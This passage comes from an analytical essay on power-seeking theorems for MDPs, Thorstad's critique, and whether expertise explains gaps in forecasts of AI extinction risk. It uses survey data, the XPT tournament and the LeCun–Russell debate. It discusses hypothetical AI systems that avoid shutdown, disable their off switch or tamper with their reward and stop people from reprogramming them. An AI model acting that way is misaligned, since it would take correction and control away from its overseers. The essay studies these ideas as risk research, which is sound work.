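| Judging how such goals are distributed | Is a goal that favours shutdown as likely as its swapped partner? | some probability, and experience of training models |
| Linking the result to human disempowerment | How much control over people would the system need, and could it get it? | none of these |

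The statements use sets, permutations, averages and limits, and the paper explains most of the terms it borrows from reinforcement learning. The most likely mistakes are logical ones. For example, where the larger set has an extra option, a hurried reader will think that more reward functions favor the larger set than the smaller one in every orbit, rather than in at least one. A mathematician who has never heard of reinforcement learning should find this mistake easier to avoid than an engineer who trains robots.

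Checking the conditions takes some practice with MDPs. Suppose a robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a room with four places where it can wait, and the right door leads to two such rooms with a passage between them. If both doors lock behind the robot, it has four places to settle on the left and eight on the right. These two sets of places don't overlap, and each place on the left can be paired with a different one on the right, so going right tends to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward. Now suppose the left door stays unlocked. The robot will still usually end up on the right, but going left first is never a mistake, because the robot can come back and average reward ignores the detour. A reader can see this without having trained a neural network, but will probably miss it if they aren't used to asking which moves an agent can undo.

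Whether a trained system has a reward-like goal is a question about machine learning. People who train models know which algorithms search for high-scoring plans and which only strengthen past behaviour, and Turner's doubts about reward depend on that difference. Thorstad mentions, but doesn't pursue, a related doubt about whether artificial agents are well described as optimising goals at all.

Ordinary reasoning about probability is enough to notice that the argument needs the symmetry premise about the distribution of goals. Estimating how far real goals depart from symmetry is much harder and requires evidence about what designers want and what training produces.

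Expertise in reinforcement learning helps very little with the last task. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of human disempowerment, many of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and that POWER matches none of them. What a machine could do to people depends on computer security, institutions and how people defend themselves, and someone who proves theorems about MDPs has no special expertise in these.

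### Doing the work and understanding it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied what outsiders can learn about a technical field. A person with *contributory expertise* can do the work of the field and add to it. A person with *interactional expertise* understands the work from long immersion in practitioners' conversation, but can't do it. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

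Collins is his own best example. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and in 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project. Using an objection borrowed from a disaffected LIGO scientist, Collins argued that Barish couldn't confidently build detectors four kilometres long without more research on noise in the 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the prototype already measured movements precisely enough, and that making the machine a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the improvement. Collins could make the objection and see the force of the reply, although, according to an American Scientist review of the two sociologists' book, he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

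Collins and Evans also propose a bolder hypothesis, that in principle no test using language alone could tell an interactional expert from a contributory one. They didn't really believe it when they began testing it on blind people in 2007, and they were surprised not to find where it failed. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to prove or disprove, because someone may fail such a test for lack of contact with the field, or pass it after learning from more than conversation.

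Being able to talk about the theorems isn't enough for the tasks that involve mathematics, because someone has to check whether the copy exists. Interactional expertise could help much more with judging what training does to a model's goals, where a lot of the relevant knowledge is informal and passes between colleagues. But not every well-read forecaster is an interactional expert. *Expertise revisited II* objects to justifying an outsider's contribution just by invoking the concept, so the forecaster would have to show the understanding independently.

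Most careful outsiders have a more limited kind of knowledge. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the sociologists' book, lists it as "primary source knowledge", which comes from reading a field's literature and may miss what people in the field consider important. For example, according to Ofer, the second version of Turner's paper claimed to prove that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources, but the later version only conjectures this. A careful reader of the second version would have been wrong about what Turner had proved. Someone who read only the published paper also wouldn't learn of Turner's later doubts about these results.

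*Third Wave of Science Studies*, an earlier paper by Collins and Evans, explains why distance from a field can make people too confident. They call the scientists directly involved in a controversy the *core-set*. These scientists keep hearing counterarguments, so they are slow to become certain. Other scientists learn about the work through summaries, which have to simplify, and in the short term they often become more certain than the core-set. The power-seeking theorems partly fit this pattern. Turner and colleagues say in their conclusion that they haven't mathematically proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, whereas Carlsmith's brief summary in his talk left out the theorems' conditions. A sceptic who has read only a summary of Thorstad's objections could become too confident for the same reason.

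Collins and Evans add that we must decide which fields are relevant before deciding who is an expert in them. On their view, scientists have no special authority outside their specialisms. So the question "Do experts in reinforcement learning understand instrumental convergence better?" is too broad. People who prove results about optimal policies, people who train language models and people who defend computer networks are specialists in different parts of the argument.

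### Who noticed which mistakes

If the division into tasks is right, people with different backgrounds should have found different mistakes. The table lists the main corrections to the theorems or to common interpretations of them.

| Problem | Who noticed it | Knowledge used |
|---|---|---|
| Informal summaries made the theorems sound as if they covered reversible choices and most random environments | Ofer | MDPs |
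| Turner's early interpretation of a theorem linking POWER to what is likely to be optimal was partly circular | Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, after which Turner corrected it publicly | MDPs and probability |
| Optimal policies are a poor model of trained systems | Richard Ngo, and later Turner | how training works |
| A count of reward functions isn't a probability for one agent | Thorstad, though Turner and colleagues had raised the point in a footnote | probability, but no reinforcement learning |

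Ofer says he has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science, with a thesis on language processing and machine learning but not deep learning. This is more technical training than most forecasters have. But he doesn't seem to have needed experience training large neural networks to make his objections, which are about chance, cycles and reversible moves. He found them by going through the definitions and constructing small environments that didn't meet those definitions. Some of his claims went too far, as the coffee robot shows, and seeing that takes the same kind of knowledge.

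The circularity was harder to spot, because a reader has to know exactly how POWER is calculated. But once Shah and Kosoy had noticed it, Turner could explain the corrected picture to anybody, using Shah's example of a student choosing between college and trade school. So experts may have a much larger advantage in finding mistakes than in understanding them afterwards. A generalist who waits for the corrections can benefit from most of the experts' work, but will sometimes be a year or two behind.

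Thorstad's objection about counting matters most for predicting what an AI system will do, and it required the least technical knowledge. That is evidence against the idea that only specialists can read the theorems properly. The researchers who proved the theorems had seen the problem themselves, which suggests that specialists did not overlook something obvious.

Four is a small number of corrections, and it includes only those made in public. We don't know how many other people misread the paper and never found out, and most of them were probably not specialists. Ofer gave one example, an influential critic of AI safety who seemed to think an early version of the paper formalised the whole instrumental convergence thesis. Ofer thought the only convergent goal the paper tries to address is self-preservation.

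### A slip about 1-cycles

Thorstad's paper contains a small mistake that shows how someone can do one of these tasks correctly and get another wrong. He writes that agents will tend to avoid *1-cycles*, which he describes as "states which can only transition into themselves", but that description fits terminal states. Under Definition 3.2 of the 2021 paper, a state is terminal if *every* action is certain to keep the agent there, and a 1-cycle if *at least one* action is.

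In the coffee robot's office, the Desk, the Kitchen and Off are 1-cycles, because the robot can stay in any of them. Only Off is a terminal state. The Corridor is neither, since the robot has to keep walking.

Under the paper's definition, the claim that agents tend to avoid 1-cycles would be false here. If the four rewards are independent uniform draws and the robot maximises average reward, settling in one of the three 1-cycles is best in 19 draws out of 24, or about 79%. In the other five, the robot does best by walking back and forth between the Corridor and one of the neighbouring rooms. Corollary 6.14 covers only one particular 1-cycle at a time, and the inference from it to shutdown avoidance holds only for terminal states.

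Thorstad explains in a footnote that he left out Corollary 6.14 to keep his paper from becoming too mathematically demanding. That choice may explain his mistake about discount rates in the eight-state example. He also says that he considers only deterministic policies while the original results cover stochastic ones as well. In fact, the original results also use only deterministic policies, and he has left out randomness in the environment. A reader needs to know some MDP theory to catch this mistake. He also lists a 2020 book chapter on merging with AI among the follow-up theorems, but it is by a different Turner, which a reader can discover just by looking at the bibliography.

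None of this weakens Thorstad's main objection. In the eight-state example, we can work out which of the 1,680 reward functions favour shutdown by looking at where the agent can go, whatever we call the states. His example of the old lady he could help or rob doesn't involve cycles. In the Dreamland argument, he says we can't conclude much about shutdown from its being a 1-cycle, and the argument is the same if we replace "1-cycle" with "terminal state".

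These mistakes would matter more to someone who relied on Thorstad to learn the theorems. That person might expect impatient agents to avoid shutdown as reliably as patient ones, which isn't true in the toy world with the long Hallway. Thorstad misread some of the theorems' statements but was right about what we can infer from the count about one agent. Turner, by his own later account, proved correct theorems but had the wrong picture of how reward relates to a trained agent's goals.

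### From a theorem to a forecast

To see how much these mistakes could matter, suppose we want to know how likely a future AI system is to seek power. Let q be the probability that its learned goals resemble a symmetric draw. This means that the system has a reward-like goal and that training could about as easily have produced any rearrangement of it. If the goals do resemble a symmetric draw, let a be the chance that the system seeks power, and if they don't, let b be that chance. Then

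P(power-seeking) = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.1 and that a forecaster raises a from 0.6 to 0.9 in response to reading the theorem.

| q | Forecast before the theorem | Forecast after the theorem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

The change is always 0.3 × q, so the theorem hardly affects the forecast of someone who thinks symmetric draws describe training badly. The 2021 guarantee is too weak to justify a rise to 0.9 anyway. The 2022 version could justify it if nine non-overlapping swaps were available and we ignored ties, since a nine-to-one ratio gives 90%.

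We can use the same formula to calculate how much a technical misreading distorts a forecast. Suppose a forecaster doesn't notice that the theorem's conditions fail in the relevant environment, and so sets a at 0.9 instead of 0.6. If q is 0.1, the forecast is too high by 0.03, which is less than most people's uncertainty about the whole question. If q is 0.8, it is too high by 0.24. Being able to follow the statements and check the conditions therefore improves the forecast a lot for someone who believes the symmetry premise, but very little for someone who rejects it.

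In this example, disagreement about q affects the forecast more than reading the theorem does. A forecaster who moves from q = 0.1 to q = 0.8 goes from 0.15 to 0.50 before reading the theorem, and from 0.18 to 0.74 after reading it, so the theorem increases the effect of q.

A low value of q isn't necessarily reassuring, because b might be high and the theorems don't constrain it. Customers might want systems that put finishing their tasks above almost everything else, and developers might get very good at building them. If b were 0.7 and q were 0.1, the forecast would be about 0.7 with or without the theorem. These numbers are also not probabilities of catastrophe. If power-seeking had a one-in-twenty chance of ending in human disempowerment, a rise in the probability of power-seeking from 0.50 to 0.74 would raise the probability of that outcome from 0.025 to 0.037, and we would have to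 justify the one-in-twenty figure separately.

### Who can estimate q

We can write q as the probability that the system has a reward-like goal times the probability that such a goal resembles a symmetric draw. If a forecaster starts with 0.5 for the first factor and 0.2 for the second, q is 0.1. An expert then convinces her that trained systems very often have reward-like goals, so she raises the first factor to 0.9. Because the second factor is still 0.2, q rises only to 0.18, and her forecast after the theorem rises from 0.18 to about 0.24. Knowing whether systems have goals helps little without knowing how those goals are distributed.

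People who train models seem best placed to estimate both factors. They see runs that never appear in papers, including ones that failed in strange ways. They may also know whether repeating a training run with a different random starting point tends to produce the same habits, which is close to what the second factor describes. Studying only optimal policies doesn't teach any of this, because the theory takes the goal as given.

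Even Thorstad gives some support to the view that experts have an advantage here. He says that the success of some arguments about power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about a system's architecture. He also thinks we can't infer how a given agent behaves from claims about most value functions without assumptions about its capacity to learn and its training environment. People who build these systems know much more about these matters than most philosophers and forecasters do. An outsider's knowledge also goes out of date. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise decays or becomes distorted without continued contact with practitioners, and AI training methods change quickly. Turner himself revised his view of reward-seeking after language models became the usual starting point.

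The case against an expert advantage also starts with Turner. In his note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he writes that the post gives "a cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions". He expects it to harm readers' intuitions about alignment research unless they have absorbed his later essay on reward. If he is right, learning the formalism made some people worse at estimating q, at least for a while. Someone who has spent weeks with a model in which every agent has a reward function may stop asking whether real agents have one. A person who had never read the paper would have avoided that mistake, though not necessarily others.

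Experts on training also disagree about the same evidence. Turner and gwern disagree about when a system aims at reward, and Turner and Hubinger disagree about what we can infer from counting the ways a network could turn out. A generalist who listens to several such experts and takes a middle position may do as well as any one of them, but only if the generalist can tell which arguments are serious. Interactional expertise is supposed to provide roughly this ability.

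The case against an edge seems strong for people with expertise in MDP theory, and much weaker for people who train models and study how they behave in new situations. But even the second group has little direct evidence, because q is about systems more capable than the ones they have trained. Their experience could be a good guide to those systems, or it could mislead them, as experience with simple game-playing agents would have misled people about language models.

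Researchers should be able to test some of this. Before running the experiment suggested earlier, with many trained agents in an unfamiliar building, they could ask careful generalists and people who train models to predict how many agents will avoid the off switch and how many will settle in each room. If the generalists did just as well after reading a few papers on how trained agents behave in new situations, it would be hard to argue that estimating q takes years of experience training models.

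## Whether experts' risk estimates rest on the theorems

AI experts tend to rate the danger from AI much higher than professional forecasters do. If the power-seeking theorems are the reason for this gap, many of those experts must know the theorems and rate the danger higher because of them. There is some evidence on the first condition and almost none on the second. The available evidence suggests that the theorems explain at most a small part of the gap.

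### The gap in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI or another of the risks. They worked in teams over four stages, and the institute offered prizes for well-argued reasons. Forecasts about distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked yet, so for these the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

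The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give the results for AI in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* "Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Median forecast of extinction caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. With 29 experts, the median is the fifteenth-highest forecast. If a theorem had raised the forecasts of only five experts, removing its influence could lower the median by at most five places in the ranking. The theorems would probably need to have influenced a large part of the group to account for much of the gap.

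The experts also disagreed with each other. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores had a median risk estimate of 0.24%, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. Five people are too few to prove much, and a good reciprocal score may just mean that someone knows how superforecasters think. Still, these low estimates are a reason to doubt that experts as a group see a danger that generalists miss.

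### The reasons the teams gave

Each team wrote up the main arguments from its discussions, and the institute's summary quotes many of them. The quoted arguments include instrumental convergence in substance. One team wrote that an AI system might cause extinction by deliberately removing a threat, or as a side effect of using something people need to survive. Its example was a system that reduces the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

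Another team reported a longer argument that came partly from its AI expert. A system might find it easier to tamper with whatever provides its reward than to earn the reward as intended. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down, and it could protect its reward only by stopping them. This is the most technical version of the idea in the summary. It assumes that the system wants its reward, which Turner came to doubt, and it doesn't involve counting reward functions.

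The reasons in the institute's summary don't include the phrase "instrumental convergence" or any theorem. This is only weak evidence that nobody had the theorems in mind, since people writing for a mixed team have little reason to cite a highly mathematical paper. Still, the tournament offered prizes for persuasive reasons and took place after the 2021 paper had appeared at NeurIPS, so an expert who thought the theorems settled something had a good opportunity to bring them up.

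Several teams gave as a reason for scepticism that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. One argued that even a machine obsessed with paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island for people, and that a system trying to avoid being switched off would be unlikely to see remote villages as a threat. A forecaster who argues this way grants that the system has a motive to resist shutdown but disputes how far it would go. In Thorstad's terms, such a forecaster can accept Goal Pursuit and still reject the extreme version, so more theorems about shutdown wouldn't change their mind.

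Another forecaster thought AI systems would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people are a useful resource. That disaster would count as the permanent disempowerment of humanity in Carlsmith's argument, but it wouldn't count as extinction, so part of the gap may come from the question the institute asked.

### Other explanations for the gap

After the tournament, the institute asked participants what they would forecast if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070.

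| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row differs from the earlier table because only some participants answered the later survey.) As a ratio, the gap shrinks a lot when AGI is assumed and there is more time for something to go wrong. In percentage points, it rises from about 1.8 to 5, then falls to 4. So timing probably explains some of the disagreement, but how much is unclear. The theorems have no bearing on that part, because they aren't about when powerful AI will arrive.

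Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of his team's disagreement over AI's impact this century came from differing views about how powerful AI would become. Many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. These colleagues lacked technical knowledge of what AI systems can do, but someone could have that knowledge without knowing anything about MDPs.

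The experts also weren't a random sample of people who know about AI. A commenter on the institute's summary, citing the full report, noted that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement have discussed AI risk for years, and some of them probably became experts on it because they were already worried. The same commenter suspected anchoring. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median of 3% is close to that. Another participant, whose own forecast was 22%, thought that people had treated the published estimates of Carlsmith and the philosopher Toby Ord as the most alarming position a reasonable person could hold. If so, the informal argument influenced the forecasts partly through earlier published estimates.

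The tournament's organisers have since suggested a less flattering explanation, that strong believers in AI risk may look more freely for confirming evidence when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. These believers made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The same pattern may also fit people who sincerely believe that the danger begins only once AI is much more capable.

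### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the institute arranged a long conversation between sceptics and worried experts, which should have helped if the sceptics simply hadn't heard the argument properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It brought together 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts, and 11 concerned experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended.

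Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours, about twice the time Ofer reported spending on the 2021 paper. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these changes.

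This is strong evidence against the idea that sceptics would worry if they understood the informal case. It is weaker evidence about the theorems, because nobody compared sceptics who were shown the theorems with sceptics who weren't. But the researchers also found that the sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. Using a theorem to predict what an AI system will do requires several steps, including a claim about how training distributes goals, so a sceptic of this kind could verify the proof and still not change their forecast.

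The sceptics said that demonstrations would affect their views. One of the best *cruxes* (questions whose answers should change people's minds) was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself independently and avoid being shut down. The shutdown tests on language models are more direct evidence on this question than the theorems are. Even so, the researchers expected one of their top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap.

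Most of the remaining disagreement was about the longer term. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups also disagreed about how common it would be for AI systems to develop goals that might lead to human extinction. Of the disagreements the institute lists, this one is closest to the theorems, but it is about which goals systems will have, and the theorems take goals as given.

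We don't yet know which group is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had been answered, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk. The scores therefore don't show whose long-range estimates to trust.

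### How many AI researchers know the idea

The tournament's AI experts included people who study the risk for a living, but few AI researchers in general seem to know the term "instrumental convergence" well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. He also invited researchers from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers in his sample.

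The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Among academics, the figure for little or no familiarity was 70%. NeurIPS had published the best-known power-seeking theorems a few years earlier, so publication there clearly hadn't made the idea common knowledge among the conference's authors. (Some may have known it under another name, such as "power-seeking".)

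Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with its premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further and cites his survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety ideas.

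The survey doesn't establish that. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to familiarity. The same pattern appeared with *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, though that idea doesn't include any claim that machines will seek power. Only 15% of those who knew the term agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Knowing either term may mostly show that someone has spent time around people who worry about AI.

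In a small experiment on exposure, Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, including an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small and uncertain to attribute to the readings. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading if the groups were equal, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of a short reading is also weak evidence about the effect of years in a field.

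The group averages are more revealing, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

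The groups hardly differ on whether self-preservation will emerge, but they differ greatly on whether we can control it and whether the risk is overstated. This fits the tournament, where sceptics could accept a motive to resist shutdown and still think extinction very unlikely. Two things weaken the comparison. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The survey's first statement was also about drives that "spontaneously emerge", while the usual argument for instrumental convergence is that a machine needs no such drive.

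Technical knowledge had no simple relationship to concern. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts than the others, and 43% of all respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

### The 2019 exchange about coffee

Experts who know the argument well also disagree about it. In the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no instinct to dominate. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

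Russell answered with an MDP version of his coffee robot, in which a person might switch the robot off and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He wrote that the robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, and that this requires no hatred or survival instinct. He called this "a simple mathematical observation". It is correct if pressing the button has no drawback for the robot, but in the earlier office example, where disabling the switch took time, a small enough risk wasn't worth the delay.

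LeCun said he fully understood the argument but thought it would matter only if people who could build superintelligent machines were foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He also thought that if a safeguard failed, people could correct the objective, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks, or build other machines to stop the dangerous one. Russell thought the same episode showed that a company had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

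LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of animals that don't try to dominate. His claim about instrumental goals is false of an optimal agent, which will do whatever earns the most reward, however indirectly, but it may be true of animals and trained networks. So knowing about MDPs would help LeCun see what Russell had proved, but it wouldn't help him judge whether real machines will behave that way.

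Zador objected that killing people is risky, because they might retaliate. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk, he said, would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He thought killing everyone would almost never be the best plan. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something we want to avoid. The later theorems support Russell on this point, at least for the environments they cover, because they are about whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown. But they don't address Zador's main objection, which was about different plans for one goal, because they compare different goals.

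Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not, and was unsure himself. Francesca Rossi, who also took part, agreed that aligning values was still a research problem but was more optimistic than Russell.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner writes that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but doubts that anyone significantly changed their mind. The debaters' positions have since moved further apart. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability of doom below 1%, and a 2024 article on managing extreme AI risks whose authors include Bengio and Russell. Bengio and LeCun also took opposite sides in a public debate about existential risk. If the theorems settled the matter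 for anyone who could read them, we wouldn't expect two researchers of this standing to disagree so much years after the theorems were published.

The informal argument is older than the theorems. Omohundro made it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, while the earliest power-seeking theorem that Thorstad lists dates from 2015. Turner published his first post on the subject in December 2019, about two months after The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reported on the exchange, so his work can't be what first convinced Russell. But it could have made people who were already worried more confident, or influenced people who entered the field later.

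### Persuading experts and informing them

Some people hoped the theorems would convince sceptical researchers. An early reader praised Turner's work for making instrumental convergence rigorous enough to survive outsiders' scrutiny. Turner replied that two NeurIPS reviewers had been very favourable and one very negative, and that he had since fixed the real shortcomings the negative reviewer found. He planned to wait until the work passed peer review before showing the arguments to LeCun and others.

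After publication, a colleague told Turner that the paper had been useful in this way. Turner had written in a retrospective on his research that he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. A commenter, almost certainly Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, asked why, since understanding power-seeking seemed useful. Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but that people were unlikely to look back and say that alignment might have gone unsolved without it. Krakovna had also worked on limiting the side effects of AI systems, and she later co-wrote the 2023 result about trained agents.

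Krakovna (if it was her) replied that someone might well say this, because researchers could build on Turner's formalism to design systems without incentives to seek power. She added that the paper could help convince machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. She had often referred DeepMind researchers to it, especially those in reinforcement learning, to explain convergent instrumental goals. She thought a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than Omohundro's essay.

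There is some independent evidence that the form of an argument matters to AI researchers. Field describes about 100 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with them in 2022, which suggested that they prefer technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. A theorem about MDPs fits that preference well, but researchers' preference for one presentation of an argument doesn't make the argument stronger.

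A reinforcement-learning researcher who reads the 2021 paper might become more worried because the notation gets her to take the coffee argument seriously for the first time. She would then have learned something, though she could have learned it from Omohundro. She might also take "most reward functions" to mean that most AI systems will resist shutdown. In that case, despite her technical background, she would have come to believe something the paper doesn't prove.

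An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could randomly assign reinforcement-learning specialists to read either the 2021 paper or an equally long informal essay by an equally respected author, then ask them how likely an advanced AI system is to resist shutdown. They could then explain to both groups what "most" means and why the count of reward functions isn't a probability for one system, and ask again. If the paper's readers gave higher estimates at first, but their estimates fell to the essay readers' level after the explanation, the theorem's extra influence would have come from a misreading. If their estimates stayed higher, they would presumably have found something in the paper that the essay lacked, and the researchers could ask them what it was.
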